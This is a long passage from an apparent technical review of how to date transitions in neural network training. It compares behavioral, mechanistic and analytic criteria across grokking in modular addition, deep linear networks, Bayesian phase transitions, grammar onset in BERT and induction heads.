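How much the network depends on the circuit varies with the examples used to test it. On a training pair, the memorized table and the circuit may both give the right answer, so the network can lose one and still answer correctly with the other. On a test pair, the table doesn't help, so a right answer must come from the circuit or from luck. The network can therefore need the circuit for test pairs while it can still answer training pairs from the table. Excluded loss is computed on training pairs,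 so it shows when the network can no longer answer those from the table.

An ablation shows that a model depends on a component only at the checkpoint where researchers perform it. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting an induction head from the final model shows that this model depends on the head, but not that the head's formation gave the model its new ability. In an experiment they describe, Olsson and colleagues tested the stronger claim by altering the attention computation so that a single layer could carry out induction. One-layer networks then learned to use long contexts, which they otherwise never did, and the transition came earlier in deeper networks.

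Displacement is the hardest to measure because nobody has described the memorized table as fully as the circuit. Researchers have to infer the table's disappearance, for example by comparing test loss with restricted loss, which is the loss with the key frequencies alone. The difference is the damage done by everything outside those frequencies. In Nanda and colleagues' finished network, test loss is still about three times restricted loss, so some interference remains.

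Another way to date the change is to count directions in the weight matrices. Mehendale and Chopra simplified one matrix at a time and counted how many of its strongest directions they had to keep for the outputs to stay within 10% of the original. Depending on the matrix, the count was 27 to 53 at 3,000 steps before the 95% crossing, 11 to 17 at the crossing, and 9 to 14 at 3,000 steps after it. For three of the four matrices, the count had completed half its fall by a point 740 to 960 steps before the crossing. But the effective rank of one of those matrices, which counts directions whether or not the outputs depend on them, fell most steeply about 900 steps after the crossing. The compression that Truong measured in the embedding came later still. Dating the old solution's disappearance therefore requires deciding whether to count leftovers that remain in the weights without affecting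 the output.

The gap between these dates depends on the task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to a task in which a network predicts whether two numbers have the same parity. In one run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Yet on this task restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. The thousands of epochs of visible circuit formation in modular addition are therefore not a general rule.

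### Circuits that arrive in parts

So far "the circuit" has been one thing with several measurements. Many circuits have parts, and the parts can form at very different times.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the method from modular addition to other operations with a similar algebraic structure. In their main experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned to predict which reordering of five objects results from performing two reorderings in succession. There are 120 reorderings, which make 14,400 ordered pairs, and the network trained on 40% of these pairs.

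The network solves this with what mathematicians call representations, which assign a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The angles in modular addition are a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The finished network uses two representations. The "sign" representation assigns a single number, +1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation assigns a different four-by-four matrix to each reordering.

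The network's outputs matched the sign representation from around epoch 250 and the standard representation from around epoch 50,000. Both belong to the final circuit, so the epoch when the circuit first appears and the epoch when its main part appears differ by a factor of about 200. The sign representation cannot solve the task because it only halves the candidates to 60, and guessing among those is right less than 2% of the time. Deleting it from the finished network's logits raises the loss to only 0.0006, while deleting the standard representation raises it to 7.23.

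Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases as in modular addition but call them "partially overlapping". Memorization lasts until about epoch 2,000, so the sign representation formed in the middle of it. They put circuit formation between epochs 2,200 and 87,000 and cleanup between 87,000 and 120,000. In modular addition, excluded loss levels off when cleanup starts. Here it rises through both circuit formation and cleanup, so it cannot mark the boundary between them. The phases are useful for describing what is mostly happening, but their boundaries are weak reference dates.

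A second network, with different starting weights, grokked twice. Its test loss first dropped as memorized components disappeared and the standard representation took over. The loss then stalled while the network learned another representation, with five dimensions, at around epoch 100,000, and then dropped again. A single transition date for this run would leave out one of the two drops. When a circuit has identifiable parts, it is better to track each one separately, as Chughtai and colleagues did for their main network by plotting restricted and excluded loss for each representation.

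These losses have the same names as Nanda and colleagues' measures but are different quantities. Chughtai and colleagues delete components from the hidden layer, while Nanda and colleagues delete them from the logits. Steps or epochs from the two papers would therefore not be directly comparable even if the tasks were the same.

The parts in Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, have different jobs. Their two-layer transformer adds modulo 59, but the numbers may be hidden behind variables. Given c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, it has to work out b + 19. The finished network does this with three operations:

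- **Binding:** In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable from the preceding position.
- **Routing:** The final position looks up which variables the sum mentions, and in the second layer it attends to the numbers that carry those names.
- **Addition:** The hidden units after the second layer add the two numbers, using waves like those in Nanda and colleagues' network.

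Exoo and colleagues defined seven progress measures for these operations. For addition, they fed pairs of numbers directly into the last part of the network. At the end of training, that part alone added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. It became accurate during the first 5,000 steps, when the network could answer sums with plain numbers but not yet sums with variables. By the end of that period, a simple classifier could recover a variable's name from the activations at the number assigned to it about 80% of the time. Routing emerged abruptly between steps 5,300 and 5,400.

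Routing was still imperfect. Exoo and colleagues had kept certain variables out of one of the two positions in the sum during training, and the network failed when one of them, b, appeared in the position it had never occupied. The network corrected this between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run showed the same two jumps at different times, and a different variable caused the late failure.

"When did the circuit form?" has at least three defensible answers in this run: by step 5,000 for addition, at about step 5,400 for a circuit that handles the usual variable questions, and at step 16,000 for one that handles all of them. A circuit that needs all its parts is complete only when the last one forms. The behavior changed at the same time as routing because the other parts that routing needed were largely in place. Measuring addition alone would have dated the change too early for variable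 questions, although that fragment of the circuit was already sufficient for addition.

### Measuring the past with the finished circuit

All of these measures rely on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the output weights of the final network, then looked for them at epoch 2,000 or 5,000. Nobody could have computed the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 during the run, because nobody knew which frequencies to keep. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual way to obtain a progress measure and warn that, for this reason, nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective.

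The larger problem is that the measure can miss a mechanism the network later replaces. Suppose a network relies on frequency 20 at epoch 5,000 and later switches to frequency 35. Calculating restricted loss would involve deleting frequency 20 at every checkpoint, so the loss would be high at epoch 5,000. Calculating excluded loss would leave frequency 20 in place, so that loss would be low. Both results would suggest that the network was still memorizing, even if it was already using frequency 20 to generalize.

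Chughtai and colleagues saw this kind of replacement when they repeated their experiment with hidden layers of 32 to 256 units. Some of the smaller networks that generalized discarded the sign representation late in training, apparently making room for a larger one that generalizes better. A restricted loss built from such a finished network would leave out the sign representation, so the reconstructed history would not show that the network had ever used it.

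Even in the finished network, researchers have to choose a cutoff for what belongs to the circuit. Nanda and colleagues chose the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" in the output weights, and Chughtai and colleagues chose representations whose match with the logits exceeds 0.005. The cutoff hardly matters when a few frequencies stand out, but it matters more in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units. One of these networks had nine key frequencies, which together explained only 71% of the variation in its logits. A different cutoff for that network could change both loss curves and the dates read from them.

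Still, there is a good reason to use hindsight. Halfway through training, the network contains both a rough circuit and a memorized table, and an ablation can give an ambiguous result because each may compensate for the loss of the other. In the finished network, removing the circuit ruins performance and removing the rest improves it. Researchers can say with confidence what the network was learning only once they have this result. Without it, they couldn't know that five of the six frequencies in the embedding made up the solution and the sixth was incidental.

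Relying on the final network is also less of a problem for a reference date than for a forecast, because researchers set reference dates after the run is over. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures cannot predict when grokking will happen, but a reference date does not have to be known during training. Testing a detector against that date is only fair if the detector does not use the same ablations.

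Nanda and colleagues mention a variant of excluded loss that needs less hindsight. It computes a separate excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest. This doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up with, and it can register a frequency that the network uses for a while and then drops. They report that the curves look broadly similar to the originals. The variant still assumes that the network will solve the task with waves. Researchers learned this by taking apart finished networks, but they can apply it to a new run from the first step.

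Lin and Wang's main experiment doesn't require a description of the circuit. At hundreds of points along the flat stretch before generalization, they branched off copies of the run, briefly raised or lowered weight decay in each copy, and then let training continue as before. In the example run, changes made before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Starting around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, the more they raised weight decay, the earlier the network generalized, and the more they lowered it, the later. Test accuracy was still at chance then, and restricted loss would not begin to fall for a long time. The experiment dates a change in how training responds to interference, which doesn't establish when a mechanism formed. It also required 3,310 branches for that one run, and it still depends on hindsight, because the response is measured by the shift in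 when the network generalizes.

The variant over all 56 frequencies also works for negative runs, in which the network never generalizes. Such a network has no finished circuit from which to read key frequencies, so the original restricted and excluded losses are undefined. Researchers could use the key frequencies from a successful run, but networks with different starting weights settle on different frequencies, so the substitutes would probably miss any partial circuit the failed network had built.

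## When has it changed, according to an exact mathematical solution?

Researchers determine behavioral and mechanistic dates after a training run. With an analytic criterion, they can calculate in advance how much a network will have learned at any step. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli did this for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

### One mode of a deep linear network

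A deep linear network has no nonlinear operation between its layers, so its weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, and it can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. The extra layers still change how it learns, because the gradient for one layer depends on the weights in the others.

Saxe and colleagues split the task into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and under suitable starting conditions the network learns each mode as if the others weren't there. For a network with two weight matrices, these symbols describe a mode:

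- s is the mode's strength in the training data, which the network has to match.
- u is the mode's current strength in the network. It is the product of a, the connection from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b, the connection from the hidden layer to the output pattern.
- u₀ is the value of u when training starts.
- τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and it sets the time scale. At a learning rate of 0.0005, τ is 2,000 steps.

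The mode's loss is (s − ab)²/2. Gradient descent on this loss gives τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab), so by the product rule τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Saxe and colleagues assume that a = b, which is reasonable when both start small. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is tiny, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. Integrating from u₀ to a fraction f of s gives

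t_f = (τ/2s) ln[(s/u₀ − 1) · f/(1 − f)]

which is the formula in the paper with fs as the end point.

The table applies the 10%, 50% and 90% rules to three quantities from this one solution, with s = 1, u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. It measures each change from that quantity's starting value. Measuring from zero instead would shift the times for the mode and the loss by at most 0.01.

| Quantity | Onset | Midpoint | Completion |
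|---|---|---|---|
| Connection in one layer, a | 1.41 | 2.95 | 4.20 |
| Mode strength, u = a² | 2.36 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| Loss, (s − u)²/2 | 2.00 | 3.01 | 3.84 |

The onset can be anywhere from 1.41 to 2.36 depending on which quantity is used to date it, even though the exact solution has no noise, no gap between checkpoints and no doubt about the mechanism. That spread is more than 40% of the time the mode takes to get from onset to completion. The loss changes earlier than the mode because it depends on the square of the remaining error. When the mode is half learned, the error is half its original size and the loss is a quarter of its original size, so the loss has already completed 75% of its fall.

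### What moves the date

The starting value u₀ affects when the transition happens but hardly affects how long it takes. Each tenfold cut in u₀ delays the mode's onset, midpoint and completion by (τ/2s) ln 10, or about 1.15 in this example. If u₀ is one millionth, the value Saxe and colleagues used in a simulation, these times move to 5.81, 6.91 and 8.01. The time from 10% to 90% is still about 2.2, because it equals (τ/2s) ln 81, which doesn't depend on u₀. The later transition looks more abrupt on a plot of the whole run because the same rise follows a flat stretch more than twice as long.

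Depth makes the delay much more sensitive to the starting value. For three weight matrices instead of two, the equation of Saxe and colleagues becomes τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 moves the midpoint from about 9.1 to about 99, whereas the same change only doubled the delay in the two-matrix network. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.0 with either starting value.

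A task with several modes has several transitions. If a second mode has strength 0.5 and also starts at 0.001, its midpoint comes at 6.22, long after the first mode's 3.45, because weaker modes take longer to learn. The total loss reaches 90% of its fall at 5.34, when the strong mode is almost fully learned and the weak one is less than 30% learned, so this time does not mark the completion of either mode.

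### Grokking that can be calculated

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves a model that groks although it has no hidden layer. A linear "student" learns to copy a fixed linear "teacher" from random inputs. In the simplest version, each is a list of weights, one per input dimension, and training shrinks the difference between the two lists.

Test loss falls later than training loss because a finite training set varies more in some directions than in others. Where the training inputs vary little, an error in the student's weights adds little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same error adds more to the test loss.

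Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and let η be the learning rate. When r is below 1, both losses end up falling at the same exponential rate, with the test loss larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². It therefore reaches any given low level later, by

Δt = ln[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²]

At a learning rate of 0.01, the delay is about 41 steps with ten examples per dimension (r = 0.1), 716 steps with two (r = 0.5) and 56,400 steps when r = 0.9.

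To turn the loss into an accuracy, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as right when its squared error is below a limit ε. Accuracy is then about 95% when the loss equals ε/4. Their formula for the delay doesn't contain ε, but only because it is the limit for very small ε. We can get the delay at ordinary values of ε from their late-time formulas for the two losses. For r = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the approximate results are:

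| Error limit ε | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Test accuracy reaches 95% | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 590 | 10,000 | 9,400 |
| 0.001 | 2,410 | 22,900 | 20,500 |
| 0.000001 | 31,400 | 74,100 | 42,600 |
| Limit as ε shrinks to zero | No limit | No limit | 56,400 |

At ε = 0.001, the value used in most of the paper's plots, the limiting formula gives almost three times the actual delay. The formula is much more accurate when training data are plentiful, but near r = 1, anyone who quotes it as the grokking time should also give ε.

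Changing the initial weights has the same effect as changing the limit ε. If the student's weights start three times as large as the teacher's, both losses are five times as large throughout training, which is equivalent to dividing ε by 5. An experimenter who varied only the initial weights would see a longer delay and might look for a cause in how the network learns.

In this model, some runs are also certain never to grok. When r is above 1, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, so without weight decay the student never corrects its errors there. The test loss levels off at 1 − 1/r of its starting value, which is a third for r = 1.5. For r = 1.5 and ε = 0.001, test accuracy stays near 4% however long training lasts. In an ordinary experiment, a run that hasn't grokked by the last step might still do so with more training.

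### Does grokking imply a change of mechanism?

This model has no moment of change, because the student's errors shrink smoothly from the first step and nothing special happens to the loss when accuracy jumps. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking here is an artifact of how they define accuracy and involves no move from "memorization" to "understanding". *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same point about their result and reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models rather than neural networks.

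The linear student's test accuracy rises steeply after a long delay, even though it has no hidden units in which a circuit could form. That pattern is therefore not enough to show that one mechanism has replaced another. A mechanism may still change in the modular addition network. Nanda and colleagues based their account of that network on ablations, which provide evidence that an accuracy curve can't.

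Other solvable models do connect grokking to an internal change. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) lists several that explain it by a move from "lazy" learning, in which a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, to "rich" learning, in which the features change. Another model it lists describes grokking as a first-order phase transition, in which a system switches abruptly between two competing states.

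Even when a model does learn a feature, using accuracy to date the learning may give the wrong time. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a solvable model with one useful feature planted among irrelevant ones. The weight on the useful feature can approach its correct value while leftover weight on the irrelevant ones delays or prevents high test accuracy. A mechanistic criterion would then correctly count the feature as learned, even if test accuracy never rose enough to meet an accuracy criterion.

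### A date counted in samples

Some theories locate a transition exactly, but not in training time. The main example comes from Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities using the data. The result, called the posterior, depends on the number of training examples, n. Bayesian learning has no training steps because it doesn't gradually adjust a single set of weights.

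For large n, singular learning theory approximates how strongly the posterior disfavors a region of similar solutions by

F = n·l + λ ln n + c

Here l is the loss of the best solution in the region, and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that the LLC estimates. The term c collects the terms that change little with n. The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. With few examples, that can be around a simple solution with a higher loss. As n grows, n·l grows faster than λ ln n, so the posterior shifts to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

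If we ignore c, solution 2 replaces solution 1 where

n(l₁ − l₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) ln n

For a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 5, the posterior switches from the simpler solution to the more complex one at about 4,170 examples. That number can't be converted into a training step. With a fixed set of 3,000 examples, the posterior favors the simpler solution whether someone trains a network on them for a thousand steps or a million.

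Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and at certain solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

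The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, and a higher coefficient, 8.5. Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each n, they saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. The match is close, but it depends on their estimate of c, which they took from the prior probability of each solution. Without c, the same equation gives about 445.

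Chen, Lau and colleagues also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Every run used 1,000 examples, and one set started near a square so that the network would pass through several solutions. Some of these runs moved from a type of square to a pentagon partway through training, with the number of examples fixed, whereas the Bayesian formula places that change at about 380 examples. The researchers never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior already favors the hexagon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

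A Bayesian transition can therefore exist without a counterpart in training, but Chen, Lau and colleagues propose that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is right, it only limits which solutions can follow one another and doesn't predict the step at which SGD will leave a pentagon.

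*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much training data a network needs before it switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) places transitions at critical strengths of L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The researchers gradually raised the penalty on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, training it to convergence at each strength. They found five prominent transitions, at which the network lost the ability to recognize particular digits. The transitions in both papers could be used to test a detector that scans across dataset sizes or penalties, but they don't provide a known transition time for testing a detector that monitors a single training run.

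### Where the solutions stop applying

The deep linear formula assumes conditions that practical networks violate. The input components must be uncorrelated, or their correlations must at least line up with the modes. The layers must also start out aligned, so that the modes don't interfere with one another. To test the formula without this alignment, Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, as well as networks with a nonlinear function, tanh, in the hidden layer. The formula approximated both reasonably well, but the modes reached half strength later than it predicts. Saxe and colleagues caution that the agreement for tanh networks probably depends on the task.

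With squared error, u settles at s, so 90% of the change is well defined. But language models and most of the grokking experiments described earlier use cross-entropy, which can keep falling after every answer is right, so there is no final value for calculating a completion date.

The formula also treats training as a smooth flow, with tiny steps and gradients computed on all the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies the noise that random batches add. It finds that the noise along each mode predicts when the network learns that mode, but describes the theory of SGD in this setting as incomplete. This gap exists even for linear networks without attention or a modern optimizer.

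Recent work has extended the theory to more architectures, though it explains the order and length of stages better than it predicts exactly when transitions happen. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, study networks whose loss alternates between plateaus and rapid drops. On a plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but moving in some directions would still lower the loss. During a plateau, the network computes only what a narrower network could, for example one with fewer attention heads. Each transition adds one or a few effective units.

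Zhang and colleagues find that the data separate the stages in linear networks, because stronger modes grow faster, while the random initial weights separate them in linear self-attention, a simplified form of a transformer's attention layer. The simplest equation in which initial weights have this effect is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of one unit. A unit that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 at time 499, when a unit that started at 0.001 has only grown to about 0.002. Doubling the starting value halves the waiting time. In the two-matrix linear network, doubling u₀ brings the midpoint forward by only 0.35, from 3.45 to about 3.11.

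The same change to an experiment can therefore affect the two models differently. Adding units hardly changes the plateaus of a linear network, but it shortens those of linear self-attention because the largest initial values are then closer together. Making all modes equally strong removes the plateaus between stages in a linear network but only shortens them in linear self-attention. Predicting when the attention model will change requires the initial weights of that run, in addition to the data and the learning rate.

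Zhang and colleagues expect that networks with large, random initial weights generally will not have such stages, and that tanh networks probably will not either. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on heuristic arguments. For deeper networks, they offer a conjecture and simulations.

The list of stages is incomplete even for linear networks. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) identifies an earlier stage in deep linear networks that start from vanishingly small weights, and the network's predictions already carry information during it. Accuracy can fall as well as rise in these networks, so a rule based on when accuracy first crosses a threshold could pick out this early stage, while one that requires accuracy to stay high would pick a later one.

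## How far apart are the dates when one run is judged in several ways?

Several studies have tracked both behavior and mechanism in the same networks, so we can compare the dates. None of these networks has an exact solution like the one for deep linear networks, so we can't also derive a date analytically. The cases are modular addition, grammar in language models, induction heads, and abilities that a network has before it shows them.

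### Modular addition: internal changes on both sides of the rise

Mehendale and Chopra give the most detailed timings. All 29 transformers that grokked in their experiments had fitted their training data by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Because this spread is so wide, the timing of a later internal change can show which event it follows. A change that follows from fitting the training data should come at about the same step in every run, while one tied to generalization should come later in runs that reach 95% later.

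The effective rank of the weights leading into the hidden units fell most steeply an average of 905 steps after the crossing, with a standard deviation of 506 steps, whether the network generalized early or late. Mehendale and Chopra defined this measure on one set of random starting weights and then trained 15 new networks to check it. The average lag was 964 steps in the first set and 850 in the new networks.

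Rank starts to fall well before its steepest drop. The fall begins 828 steps before test accuracy passes 50% and 1,888 steps before the 95% crossing. The 50% point therefore comes about 1,060 steps before the 95% crossing. We can then place the main events on one scale, including the restricted and excluded losses that track the circuit.

| Event in the transformers | Average step relative to 95% test accuracy |
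|---|---|
| Restricted loss is halfway through its fall | −1,966 |
| Effective rank begins to fall | −1,888 |
| Test accuracy passes 50% | −1,060 |
| Excluded loss is halfway through its rise | −1,026 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank falls most steeply | +905 |

Whether the rank changes before or after the behavior depends on which points we compare. The rank starts to fall before accuracy crosses 95% and falls fastest afterward. If we compare the start of each change, behavior comes first: in 28 of the 29 runs, accuracy had already passed 10% when the rank began to fall. Restricted loss leads accuracy by 1,966 steps, or by about 900 when we date both by their midpoints. More than half of the original lead came from dating accuracy near the end of its rise.

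The starting point for measuring the fall matters even more. Weight decay shrinks the random initial weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000, which lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value whether or not the network later groks. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measure compression only from step 4,000, after which the rank falls by another 60%, to roughly 24% of its initial value. The early decay accounts for 40 of the 76 percentage points lost over the whole run, so applying the midpoint rule to the full curve would date compression near the end of that decay, thousands of steps before most of these networks generalized.

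The simpler networks with one hidden layer had a longer gap. By the 99% rule described earlier, compression began an average of 6,367 steps after the 95% crossing and was steepest more than 3,000 steps later. The order was the same in all 15 networks.

Other measures of compression give different dates for these networks. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of the first weight matrix they had to keep to preserve 99% of test accuracy. That count fell from 110 at step 12,500, around the time of the crossing, to 65 at step 20,000, then rose to 89 by the end of training. But the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of the original stayed at 122 or more out of 128. The accuracy count fell because the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grew, so the outputs could change more before any answer flipped. Compression therefore comes soon after generalization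 by the accuracy count, much later by effective rank, and not at all by the output count.

The periodicity of the hidden units rises well before generalization, but Mehendale and Chopra rejected it as a warning signal because it also rises in networks that never grok. They counted it as risen once it exceeded its average over an initial baseline period by three standard deviations.

In the one-hidden-layer networks, the length of the baseline period determined the lead. A baseline of 2,500 steps gave a median lead of 10,000 steps, and a baseline of 10,000 steps gave a lead of 2,500. The signal was rising steadily, so it crossed the limit as soon as the baseline ended. It also did so in all five networks trained on random labels, where there was no rule to learn.

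### Does lower rank bring generalization forward?

Timing alone cannot show whether compression helps a network generalize. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by limiting the rank of a weight matrix from the start of training. They replaced the matrix with a product of two matrices, A and B, whose shared inner dimension sets the maximum rank. If a network has to lose directions before it can generalize, removing them in advance should make it generalize sooner.

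Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even without a limit on rank, so Mehendale and Chopra compared each rank-capped network with a control that used the same product at full rank. The table shows how many of five transformers grokked and the average step at which those runs reached 95% test accuracy.

| Maximum rank | Cap on weights into hidden units | Cap on embedding |
|---|---|---|
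| No limit (control) | 5 of 5, step 14,100 | 5 of 5, step 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5, step 14,350 | 1 of 5, step 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 | 4 of 5, step 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5, step 16,417 | None |
| 8 | 1 of 5, step 12,500 | None |

The low caps made grokking less reliable, and there is no convincing sign that any cap made it faster. A few of the averages are earlier than the control's, but they leave out the runs that failed. Five runs per setting are also too few to compare similar settings reliably. With the embedding, for example, the looser cap of 32 did worse than the cap of 24, probably by chance.

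The control matters most in the one-hidden-layer networks, where low rank would otherwise have seemed to speed up grokking. The ordinary network crossed 95% at step 12,483. Writing the first matrix as a product, with no cap on its rank, brought the crossing forward to step 1,667. With the rank capped at 32, the crossing came at step 4,133, which is about a third of the steps the ordinary network took but about two and a half times as many as the control.

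Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The caps are good evidence against the idea that the network generalizes late simply because its rank takes time to fall. But the caps don't test whether a transformer could generalize if something prevented compression during the transition, because the capped matrices still ended at an effective rank of 8 to 12, like the controls.

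The one-hidden-layer networks come closer to that test. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 reduced the late fall in effective rank from 14.9% to 0.5%, while the 95% crossing moved only from step 12,700 to step 13,400. At the higher setting, an average run never loses the 1% of rank that the compression rule requires, so it has no compression date even though it generalizes at nearly the same time.

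Mehendale and Chopra reversed this order by penalizing the sum of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its directions), which encourages low rank. By step 11,500, effective rank had fallen to 78.5, compared with 115.9 without the penalty. These networks compressed before they generalized, and they generalized 3,500 steps later than usual.

### Grammar: attention before judgment

Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, from three sets of random starting weights. They tracked one internal signal and one behavioral signal.

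The internal signal measures whether attention heads connect words that are grammatically related, such as an adjective and its noun. For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues chose the head that best identified the related word, then calculated how often these heads were right across 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles. The behavioral signal is accuracy on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical one with an error. The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

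Each onset is the point where its metric accelerates most. In every run, the structure onset, when the attention signal spikes, comes before the capabilities onset, when BLiMP accuracy accelerates. Both occur during a steep drop in training loss that spans 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The structure onset is at the start of the drop and the capabilities onset is in its second part, so the gap between them is shorter than the drop. Chen and colleagues mark the onsets on their curves but don't state a step number for each.

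Both breaks remained when continuous measures replaced the two accuracies, so the order isn't an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. The continuous measures were the attention paid to the related word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order, though. In MultiBERTs, a public set of repeated BERT runs, both changes appear to happen within the first 20,000 steps, but the saved checkpoints are too sparse to show the breaks.

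To test whether the attention structure matters for grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
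| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clear. Grammar accuracy fell from 24 points above guessing to 17, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the advantage. That supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The suppressed models also got worse at predicting words in general, which may account for some of the loss in grammar. Chen and colleagues note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

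The timing is better evidence of a connection. Suppressing the structure for a short or long period at the start of training moved its onset, and the capabilities onset still came afterward. But more structure doesn't reliably mean better grammar, since the attention score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished MultiBERTs models. Grammar can also start improving before the structure is complete. When Chen and colleagues encouraged the structure throughout training, the capabilities onset came after the structure onset but before the attention signal leveled off.

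Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found a delay between two behavioral dates. They trained language models for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. For each BLiMP pair, they identified the short phrase that contains the error and the context needed to recognize it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They divided the pairs by whether either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

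In the main model, which has 60 million weights, accuracy usually reached 80% on the exposed pairs first and on the unexposed pairs 100 to 900 steps later, depending on the type of grammar and the random starting weights. To test whether this lag could be due to chance in how the pairs were divided, Muckatira and colleagues compared it with the lags from 1,000 random divisions of the same sizes. The actual lag was significantly longer in at least two runs for five of the six grammar types that met their other criteria. The sixth had no lag, and they left it out of the main analysis.

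The random divisions don't rule out a difference in difficulty. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and those sentences may be easier for models whether or not they have seen the exact phrase. Some exposed phrases may have appeared only late in the 2,000 steps, after the model was judging them correctly. The lag is therefore weaker evidence of a move from memorization to generalization than the delay in grokking, where the experimenter chooses at random which examples to hold back.

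Muckatira and colleagues also compared the models' attention at step 100 with their attention at the checkpoint where the unexposed pairs reached 80%. In a few heads, attention to the word that determines the correct form had increased. This comparison can show that attention changed between two behavioral dates, but it cannot provide a separate mechanistic date.

They also measured the effective rank, the number of independent directions the model used to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It was higher after generalization, whereas the rank in modular addition fell. The two results are compatible because the first rank was computed from differences between activations and the second from weights. But someone looking for generalization in a language model could not assume that the rank would fall.

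### Induction heads: three signals in one window

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on random tokens repeated in the same order. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Their third signal, the in-context learning score, measures the model's behavior as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

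Their plots of formation during training use only prefix matching. By this measure, the heads form in the same window as the change in the in-context learning score. The large models have so few checkpoints that one change could precede the other by hundreds of millions of tokens without the plots showing it.

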